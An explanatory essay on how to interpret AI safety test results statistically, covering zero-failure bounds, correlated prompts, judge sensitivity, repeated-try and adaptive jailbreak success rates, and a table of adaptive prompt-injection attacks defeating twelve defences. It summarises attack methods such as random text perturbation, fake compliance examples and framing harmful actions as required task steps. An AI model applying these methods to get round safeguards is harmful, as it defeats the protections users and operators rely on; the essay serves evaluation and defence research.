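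The number of prompts required grows only with the logarithm of how much worse a wrong release is than a delay. If a wrong release were 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the number of prompts would only double. The harm rate matters far more, since a tenfold lower rate requires ten times the prompts. A more severe harm usually raises the requirement in both ways, because we also tolerate it less often. There is no agreed method for setting L or O, so two careful regulators could look at the same result with no failures and reach opposite decisions.

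### Rare harms

Some harms are too rare for any practical test of this kind to provide much evidence about them. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most that a developer could feasibly run. With r = 0.5, a test of that size with no failures less than doubles the odds in favour of the acceptable system if the unacceptable rate is below 0.0014%, about one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons category is below this rate, because nobody has measured the rates well.

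The limit of 100,000 looks low. One recent OpenAI study used about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. A test of that size would move the boundary to roughly one in a million, which may still not be low enough for a busy system. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a system that handles ten requests a second, whose operator can tolerate one bad reply a year. The paper puts the necessary failure rate at around one in a billion. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion prompts with no failures, which would take that system almost ten years to answer.

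Engineers have already met this problem in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of at most one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails about once in ten billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Predicting reliability from the history of bugs found and fixed didn't help much either. For one program in their data, testers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

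Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian methods. If an observer starts with no relevant beliefs and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The observer therefore has to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of another billion. Nearly the same formula applies to prompts. After 520 prompts without a failure, the chance that the next 520 will also produce none is about one half, and the chance for the next 10,000 is about 5%.

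An observer with strong earlier beliefs can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of it comes from those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants to conclude from a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it before the test begins. They accept such beliefs only with scientific support. The field seems to have kept this view. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also accepts that it can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, likewise starts from the premise that testing can't bound the failure rate of avionics tightly enough.

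A test with no failures can prove more if relevant inputs arrive slowly in real use but testers can run them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second. Some AI harms are similar. If a thousand people a year ask a model for help with a particular weapon, 3,000 test prompts with no harmful replies put an upper bound of one a year on the expected number of harmful replies in real use, provided the test prompts resemble what those people write.

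Testers can also estimate how often rare failures occur by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this method to estimate how often a model will give a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. They make the unsafe version by altering the model's internal activity, collect its replies, and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. A reply that is a thousand times as likely from the unsafe version therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. But the method needs access to the model's internals, so it is not a purely behavioural test. The estimate also applies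 to only one wording of the prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewrites can change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only prompts and replies. The researchers looked for extremely long and repetitive replies, which waste computing power. Their method finds the prompts with the worst replies, generates variations on them, keeps the worst of those, and repeats the process. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000. As few as 200 queries were enough for an estimate.

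This method is an exception to the rule that a tenfold rarer failure takes ten times as many prompts, and Kaur says that such a method would move the boundary. It works because length increases gradually. If a model refuses flatly until it complies, there may be no intermediate stages for the method to use. The prompts were also artificial, drawn at random from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their probabilities as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

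### Prompts from the same template

The zero-failure bound holds only if the prompts are independent. Many test suites contain families of prompts made from one template, with only a name or a topic changed. A system that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the rest, so the tenth prompt adds much less evidence than the first.

The standard correction calculates an *effective sample size* by dividing the number of prompts by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. Putting 153 into the zero-failure formula raises the bound from 0.57% to 1.9%. Kaur calls this substitution a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies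 from family to family. For the same numbers, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%.

The correlation can be far higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has over 5,000 questions generated from a set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. The average correlation between questions from the same rule was 0.896, so the design effect was about 40 and the effective sample size around 130. If a safety suite had the same structure, no failures on 5,000 prompts would put an upper bound of roughly 2% on the harm rate, whereas treating the prompts as independent would give 0.06%. Safety suites may be less repetitive, but *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks.

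According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, some benchmarks take most of their problems from two to ten sources. If each part of a benchmark has only one source, no analysis of the results can show how much another source would have changed them.

Repeated replies to one prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had received a reply worse than a fixed refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half the replies failed. Users receive individual replies, so the harm rate per reply is the one that matters to them, but the card doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

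### Test prompts and real requests

Suppose the theatre is in Montreal and tests its chatbot with 520 questions in English. The chatbot never names the murderer in the test, but it does whenever somebody asks in French. The bound of 0.57% is correct for questions like those in the test, but it doesn't limit the harm rate among the theatre's customers, which could be close to 100% if nearly all of them ask in French.

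To apply a test result to customers' use of the model, we need a linking assumption that states how the test prompts relate to the prompts customers send. For example, if no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the harm rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, so 520 test prompts with no failures bound it at 5.7%. If customers send a kind of prompt that the tester's source never produces, no multiplier, however large, gives such a bound.

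Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chats. On a measure of similarity in wording, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. This gap is unsurprising because the benchmarks consist of harmful requests. Kaur accepts that the comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks could still resemble what attackers send, but checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

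For ordinary use, a developer can link test results to behaviour after release by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each one and have the new model write the next reply. They count the bad replies to predict how common these will be after release.

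OpenAI registered predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking before its researchers could see the real rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulating deployment predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. Predictions based on deliberately challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Challenging prompts can therefore be useful for finding failures but a poor guide to whether ordinary users will see more of them.

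The link holds for users who behave like earlier users, but the sample doesn't include people who arrive after release with a new kind of attack. The researchers had the most difficulty with models that use tools, because a realistic test then has to reproduce files and outside services as well as the conversation.

### Harm that the judge misses

A clean result means that the judge flagged nothing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relation between the flagged rate f and the true harm rate θ:

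f = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Here s is the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful replies that it flags, and c is its *specificity*, the share of harmless replies that it passes. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which researchers use to correct for a judge's errors. But if the judge never flags harmless replies (c = 1) and flags nothing in the test, the corrected estimate is zero whatever the sensitivity is. The correction therefore can't show that a weak judge has missed harmful replies, even though this is the case where a weak judge is most misleading.

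We can correct the bound for harmful replies that the judge misses. If the harm rate is θ and the judge catches a fraction s of harmful replies, the flagged rate is at least sθ. The harm rate is therefore at most the bound on the flagged rate divided by s. If the judge catches 80% of harmful replies, 520 prompts with no flagged replies bound the harm rate at 0.72%. If it catches 20%, the bound is 2.9%. If nobody has measured the fraction it catches, we can't calculate a bound.

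A sensitivity of 20% is realistic. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that judged the work of AI agents handling transactions caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and on one dataset it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate. Those defects were business errors, and help with a crime may be easier for a judge to detect. A developer can measure a judge's sensitivity by giving it replies already known to be harmful, ideally ones that resemble what the tested system would produce.

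A more sensitive judge also helps with rare harms because it catches more failures from the same number of prompts. Kaur adds that a stricter scoring rule, which counts borderline replies as harmful, can make a category common enough to test. That is true, but a result with no failures is then about borderline replies, and applying it to severe ones requires another assumption.

### When a whole campaign fails

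Suppose an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, basing each one on the replies to those before, and never gets a harmful reply. This result doesn't justify an upper bound of 3% on the harm rate, because that calculation assumes the prompts are independent and drawn from a fixed source. If the expert began with a bad idea, all hundred prompts may have failed to produce a harmful reply for the same reason.

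Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. The quantity in question changes too, from the harm rate per prompt to the chance that a campaign of this kind succeeds. After one failed campaign, the 95 percent upper bound on that chance is 1 − 0.05, or 95%. After five it is still 45%. (Five teams that learned their methods from the same papers may not be independent either.)

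A campaign that fails to break a system can still be strong evidence that the system is acceptable. Kaur defines q₁ as the chance that the campaign breaks an unacceptable system and q₀ as the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unacceptable are multiplied by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), which is one ninth when q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%. If an unacceptable system responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to shift the odds as far.

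Suppose the campaign breaks 90% of unacceptable systems and 85% of acceptable ones. Failing to break a system is then unlikely whether or not the system is acceptable, and a failure shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of only 1.5. Five independent failures shift them by a factor of 7.6, which is less than one failure of the campaign that separates good systems from bad. If both chances are 90%, no number of failures shifts the odds. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a red team's record of breaking nearly everything doesn't by itself make its failures informative.

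To estimate q₁, a developer can run the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous behaviour. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. A model with no safeguards at all is too easy to break, so using one would make the campaign look better at catching flawed systems than it is. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everybody agrees is acceptable.

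### Bounds for whole conversations

Some researchers now apply the same statistics to conversations. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) began with 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 chemical or biological and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, they had other models write 100 related but milder questions. They defined several random procedures for combining these questions into conversations. In the adaptive procedure, the next question tends to be closer to the harmful goal if the tested model has just answered, and further from it if the model has refused.

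A conversation that adapts in this way is still a single random draw, because the rule for choosing questions is fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues drew 50 conversations for each goal and procedure, had GPT-4o judge the replies, and calculated a 95% interval for the chance that a random conversation would produce a catastrophic reply. For cybercrime under the adaptive procedure, the median interval was 0% to 7.1% for Amazon's Nova Premier, 19.5% to 46.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54.3% to 81.3% for DeepSeek-R1. (All three models date from 2025.)

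The 7.1% is the lowest upper bound this design can give. It requires all 50 conversations to be clean, and it comes from 1 − 0.025^(1/50), where a two-sided interval uses 2.5% instead of 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 370 clean conversations for each goal and procedure. Small samples are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. For example, 50 conversations were enough to show that DeepSeek-R1 failed more than half the time. *BEAVER* (2025) similarly used 300 random prompts per task to show with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in its privacy test were risky for each of five models.

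Another approach is to bound the risk of each turn in a conversation and combine the bounds. If a model has at least a 99% chance of being safe on each turn, multiplying these probabilities guarantees only about a 61% chance that it is safe throughout a 50-turn conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gets tighter guarantees by using regularities in how conversations develop. On six models, the observed safety was better than the guaranteed level.

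The guarantees from Wang and colleagues cover an enormous number of conversations, most of which nobody has run. But these conversations contain only questions from the lists, plus the jailbreak text that one procedure sometimes adds, so the guarantees don't cover an attacker who writes a new question. The choice of procedure also makes a large difference. When the questions came in random order, with jailbreak text added to about a fifth of them, Claude Sonnet 4's median interval for cybercrime was 2.8% to 20.5%. The upper end of that interval was less than half the upper end under the adaptive procedure.

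## How does the risk change when a request can be tried many times?

The software that runs a language model picks each token at random, using probabilities that the model calculates. (At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, but in practice models can still vary from run to run.) Suppose a customer asks the theatre's chatbot who the murderer is, and there is a 1% chance that the reply starts with a word that leads to the answer. About one in a hundred customers who ask that question will learn the murderer's name. A prompt therefore has a probability of failure, and one refusal is weak evidence of how large that probability is.

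A customer who gets a refusal can ask again. If each try has the same independent chance p of success, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of getting at least one is 9.6% after 10 independent tries and 63% after 100. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a jailbreak study that allowed 392 tries per request, enough to turn a 1% chance into 98%. For any small probability p, the chance reaches about 63% after 1/p tries, so a one-in-a-million reply becomes likely after a million tries, which attackers can write a program to send.

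The formula assumes that the tries are independent, which is reasonable if each one starts a new conversation. An attacker who learns from the refusals may need far fewer tries.

### Two systems with the same average

Imagine two chatbots that each give harmful replies to 1% of harmful prompts when tested once. In the first, which we can call Even, every prompt has a 1% chance of failure. In the second, Patchy, 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do. The table adds a third chatbot, Mixed, in which a tenth of the prompts fail 10% of the time and the others never fail. It gives the share of prompts that have failed at least once:

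| Tries per prompt | Even | Mixed | Patchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 10% | 1% |

A test that sends each prompt once can't distinguish these chatbots. If customers send a million harmful requests, spread like those in the test, and never repeat one, we should expect 10,000 harmful replies from any of the three. But the difference matters when somebody has a particular goal and keeps trying. That person will almost certainly succeed with Even eventually, whereas Patchy will always refuse 99 goals out of 100. Patchy is also easier to repair, because running the test once finds every prompt in it that fails, while Even has no particular bad prompts to find.

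For a given average success rate per try, the success rate after many tries is highest when every prompt has the same chance of success, because once the model has failed on a prompt, further tries on it do not raise the rate. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit, which can be far above the true rate.

In real models, the spread of success rates across prompts can change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models, 49 times at each of 49 settings. The single-try success rate stayed around 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made many prompts less likely to succeed. It also gave a small chance of success to more prompts that had almost never worked, and 49 tries were often enough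 for such a prompt to succeed at least once.

### Three replies or a hundred

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, examines how much a safety test misses when it collects only a few replies per prompt. Broadwater sent about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark organised by type of risk, to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The first round imitated an ordinary benchmark, with three replies per prompt at temperature 0. The second collected 100 replies per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

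In the first round, 82% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures. Three of the four models failed in 7% to 11% of replies, and the fourth failed in about 32%. In the second round, models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two, and the ranking of the models changed. Many prompts that had looked safe occasionally produced failures, even at temperature 0. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilised only after 20 to 50 replies.

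Broadwater concludes that shallow tests systematically underestimate the risk. They do underestimate the number of prompts that can fail, but not the failure rate. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, three tries will miss the problem 86% of the time, while 100 tries will almost certainly reveal it. Three replies per prompt still give the right failure rate on average, just as 100 do. If the measured rate keeps climbing as replies accumulate, the cause must be chance or a change in what the tester is counting.

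Part of the twofold gap may come from a change of measure, because Broadwater compares a benchmark score for each prompt with a failure rate for each reply, and accepts that the two aren't directly equivalent. Broadwater also counts incoherent replies as failures, along with harmful ones. The study is stronger evidence that three replies are too few to judge a single prompt than it is for any estimate of how far benchmarks misjudge whole models.

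### Extending the curve

Few testers can run 10,000 tries for every request, so researchers have looked for regular curves in smaller tests that they can extend to larger numbers of tries. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent 159 harmful requests to a range of models up to 10,000 times each, making small random changes to the text each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, without changes. With the random changes, it complied at least once with 41% of them within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000.

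The results roughly followed a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by ten always multiplies the other by the same factor. If S is the share of requests that succeed within N tries, then

−ln S = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the model. A curve through the two Sonnet results has b ≈ 0.28, so −ln S nearly halves with every tenfold increase in tries. This curve gives 75% at 6,000 tries, and in the experiment it took about 6,000 tries to reach 74%.

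Hughes and colleagues then used the first 1,000 tries to forecast the success rate at the end of the run, after 10,000 tries for text and 7,200 for images and sound. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Where the final success rate was high, they were consistently too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

With random changes, success rates after 500 tries were 3.5 to 22 times those from sending the plain text 500 times. At temperature 0, repeating the plain text added very little. If the model always gives the same reply to a fixed prompt, 500 tries are equivalent to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends that testers also report how many distinct replies they received.

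The power law seems odd at first sight because, for any single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the slower curve to differences between requests. Suppose a quarter of requests succeed on average once in 10 tries, a quarter once in 100, a quarter once in 1,000 and a quarter once in 10,000. The share that has succeeded at least once is 19% after 10 tries, 43% after 100, 68% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. The overall share climbs slowly because each harder group needs about ten times as many tries as the one before.

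Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) for p near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. This result also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the earlier data. The attack succeeded on every request to that model within the permitted tries, so no group of very hard requests slowed the curve, and success rose faster than a power law.

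### Newer forecasts from 100 tries

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread between requests to make better forecasts. The obvious method, putting each request's observed success rate into the repeated-tries formula, fails for requests with no successes because it predicts that they will never succeed. A request with a true chance of 1 in 500 per try has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100 tries, but an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000.

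Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit it to the results of n tries per request and forecast the success rate after N tries as

S(N) = 1 − [1 − S(n)] × (n/N)^α,

where α depends on how many requests have very small chances. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.3, for instance, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 80%.

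The method was tested on three attacks, two models and two judges. When used to forecast the result of 1,000 tries from 100, it was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Which attack works better can also depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than machine-written suffixes on the first try but overtook them by the fifteenth, so a test with one try per request would have misidentified the more dangerous attack over repeated tries.

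*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that there is a fixed power law. On open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent rose with the number of tries, from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 after hundreds of tries. Biroli replaces the beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely hard requests. In forecasts from 100 tries to as many as 10,000 on two Qwen models, this version's estimate of the share of requests still unbroken was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for Feng and colleagues' method. Most of these experiments added noise inside the model, which an outside attacker can't do, but the pattern also held for random changes to the text.

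Whichever curve is right, its shape after many attempts depends on a few requests. Biroli used 400, and once the attack has succeeded on nearly all of them, the curve describes only the hardest one left. Including one harder request would have changed the curve.

Errors by the judge also accumulate over many tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200, then after 100 tries it will have flagged at least one reply on 39% of the requests, even if the system never gives a harmful one. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by checking every flagged reply by hand. When Biroli had people check a sample of one model's replies, only 14% of those the main judge had flagged were harmful. The forecasts worked about as well with a stricter judge, but the success rates based on the main judge greatly overstate real harm.

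### The worst prompt among many

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst of the many prompts that users send after release will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records.

Jones and colleagues first estimate, for each test prompt, the probability q that the model gives a particular harmful output. These probabilities differ even when every prompt gets a refusal, and the largest ones help predict what a bigger sample would contain. They convert each q to a score, −ln(−ln q), take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the number of prompts it takes to find one that high. They then extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

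Suppose the most effective of 100 prompts has a success probability q of 1 in 10,000, and the most effective of 1,000 has a q of 1 in 1,000. The tenfold increase in prompts cut −ln q by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If each further tenfold increase also cuts it by a quarter, the most effective of 10,000 prompts will succeed about once in 180 tries, and the most effective of 100,000 about once in 49. A developer could make this forecast without having seen a harmful reply.

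The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and four models from the Claude family. The extreme-value method used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst probability among as many as 90,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority must have been off by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

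The forecast depends on demanding assumptions, including that the test prompts come from the same source as the later ones and that the people writing them don't adapt to the model's replies. Ten prompts determine the line, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact sentence, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled replies to estimate the chance of getting any useful instructions, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of attempts. The forecasts can help a developer decide where to look harder, but they're a weak basis for promising that a rare harm won't occur.

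### Probabilities too small to sample

Other researchers try to estimate tiny probabilities directly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) addresses a limit of ordinary sampling, which is that a sample with no failures can't show whether the probability of failure is 10^−10 or 10^−20. A service that handles billions of requests a day would fail every few days at the higher probability, but practically never at the lower one.

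A successor, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), aims to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method splits the rare event into a chain of less rare ones and multiplies their probabilities, much like the staged method Eshra and colleagues used for very long replies.

It also considers how to grade such estimates. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero is off by only a tiny amount, but it misses the failure that the developer wanted to know about. An estimate of one in a thousand is off by much more, but it mostly leads to wasted effort and false alarms. The paper therefore proposes a family of scoring rules that take both kinds of harm into account. Both papers study whether the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token, which is much simpler than whether the model produces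 a whole harmful reply.

### Multi-attempt figures in system cards

Some developers now publish success rates for several numbers of tries in their *system cards*, the reports that they release with new models. The security firm Gray Swan measured how often strong prompt injections got past Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results in the middle column. The right-hand column applies the repeated-tries formula to the single-try rate, as though every case were equally hard:

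| Attempts | Measured success | If every case were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Both the single-try rate and the formula would have been very misleading about what a persistent attacker can do. The formula was probably wrong because some cases were much harder than others, although attempts that resembled each other would have a similar effect.

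Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, separates the results by where the model is working. According to VentureBeat, an attack on a system that operates a computer through its graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. A single success rate for the model would have hidden most of these differences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, ranks Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

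A large number of attempts doesn't guarantee a strong test. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI, describes a challenge in which people emailed an assistant running Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded. This is encouraging for that assistant, which had explicit instructions never to reveal the secret in response to an email. But the attempts all had one target and were not a random sample from a fixed source, so they don't contradict the 57.1% figure, which comes from a different attack on a different kind of system.

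### New attacks and old curves

Each of these forecasts extrapolates from the results of one kind of attack. Feng and colleagues note that their fitted values are specific to the requests, attack, model and judge they used, and that the forecast may change with different requests. Biroli excludes attacks that improve their prompts step by step, because such attacks break the assumption that every try comes from the same source.

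A new attack can depart far from the curve. When Hughes and colleagues placed a long series of made-up examples of compliance before each request, the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274. More tries of the first attack would have made its curve more precise but would not have revealed this drop.

In tests by Bisconti and colleagues, Qwen3-Max failed on about 3% of prose requests and 55% of poems, with one try each. Reaching 55% by repeating the prose requests would have taken about 27 independent tries at each, even if the model was equally likely to fail on all of them, which is when failures accumulate fastest. If the failures were concentrated in a few requests, as they often are, no number of repetitions might have been enough.

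## Why do systems that pass fixed tests fail against attackers who adapt?

Suppose customers discover that the theatre's chatbot names the murderer to anyone who claims to be the play's director. The theatre collects fifty such messages, trains the chatbot to refuse them, and sends them all again. The chatbot refuses all fifty. But it had accepted whatever customers said about themselves, and the training may have taught it only to reject claims to be the director. A customer who is refused can claim to be an understudy instead, and forecasts from repeated tries don't cover an attacker who changes approach like this.

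Fixed tests also go out of date. Their prompts usually come from attacks that worked on an earlier model, and developers have had time to train newer models to refuse them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences that stop nearly all attacks in public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new ones. Developers still publish results on known attacks. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score on known injection attacks.

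A defence called Prompt Sandwiching has the same weakness as the theatre's training. When an AI agent reads outside material, such as a web page, the defence repeats the user's request afterwards to keep the model on that task. This helps against hidden instructions that tell the model to drop the task. But Nasr and colleagues found attacks that presented the harmful action as a step the task required. Repeating the task gives the model no reason to reject such a step.

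### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes prompts, scores the replies, selects the most promising prompts, and builds on them to propose the next ones.

The score has to distinguish near misses from complete failures. To someone attacking the theatre's chatbot, a chatty reply about costumes is more promising than a flat refusal. If the attacker knows only that neither reply named the murderer, the search is little better than guessing.

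The loop takes four main forms. *Gradient-based* attacks use the model's internals to calculate which token changes would make a harmful reply more likely. The best-known version uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to write a 20-token ending for a prompt. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks unreliable against language models, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. In *reinforcement learning*, the attacker is a language model trained to write prompts that score better. *Evolutionary search* keeps a pool of prompts and uses a language model to write variations on the best ones. *Human red-teamers* follow the same steps using their own judgement.

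Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared adaptation with plain repetition in *GPT-Red*. They gave an attacker model the same number of queries to use either as independent attempts or in sequence, seeing the result of each before writing the next. The attacker succeeded more often in sequence, and the advantage was greatest with many queries.

### Twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 recent defences. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each one, the researchers chose the form of attack that they thought most likely to work:

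| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
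| Protect AI Detector | Filters text | About 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters text | About 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The MELON figure is for an attacker who knew how the defence worked. An attacker without that knowledge still succeeded 76% of the time.

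Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. The 1% overstates how well Spotlighting worked, because the model in that test, MetaSecAlign, was already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, 5% of the fixed attacks worked on the model, so in a test of 80 cases Spotlighting stopped about three more. Spotlighting didn't help against evolutionary search, which succeeded in 96% of cases without it and 99% with it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the success rate of the fixed attacks only from 30% to 28%.

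The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, whether the model was used alone or with any of seven added defences. The search succeeded in 75% of cases against the model alone, and in 47% to 81% with a defence added, depending on the defence. The fixed test therefore gave no basis for choosing among these eight set-ups.

Part of the gap between fixed and adaptive results comes from repetition. The fixed attack used one template, while the search could make up to 800 queries per case. Successful searches usually needed far fewer, with a median of 13 to 110 queries before the first success, depending on the set-up. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an example in which the role of adaptation is clearer. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to an attack that the developers of Circuit Breakers had used in their own evaluation, and the modified attack succeeded every time.

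Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure. PIGuard's 71% and Circuit Breakers' 100%, for example, come from different benchmarks, kinds of harm and forms of attack. PIGuard also reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%, and a filter that disrupts so much ordinary work will probably stop some attacks by accident.

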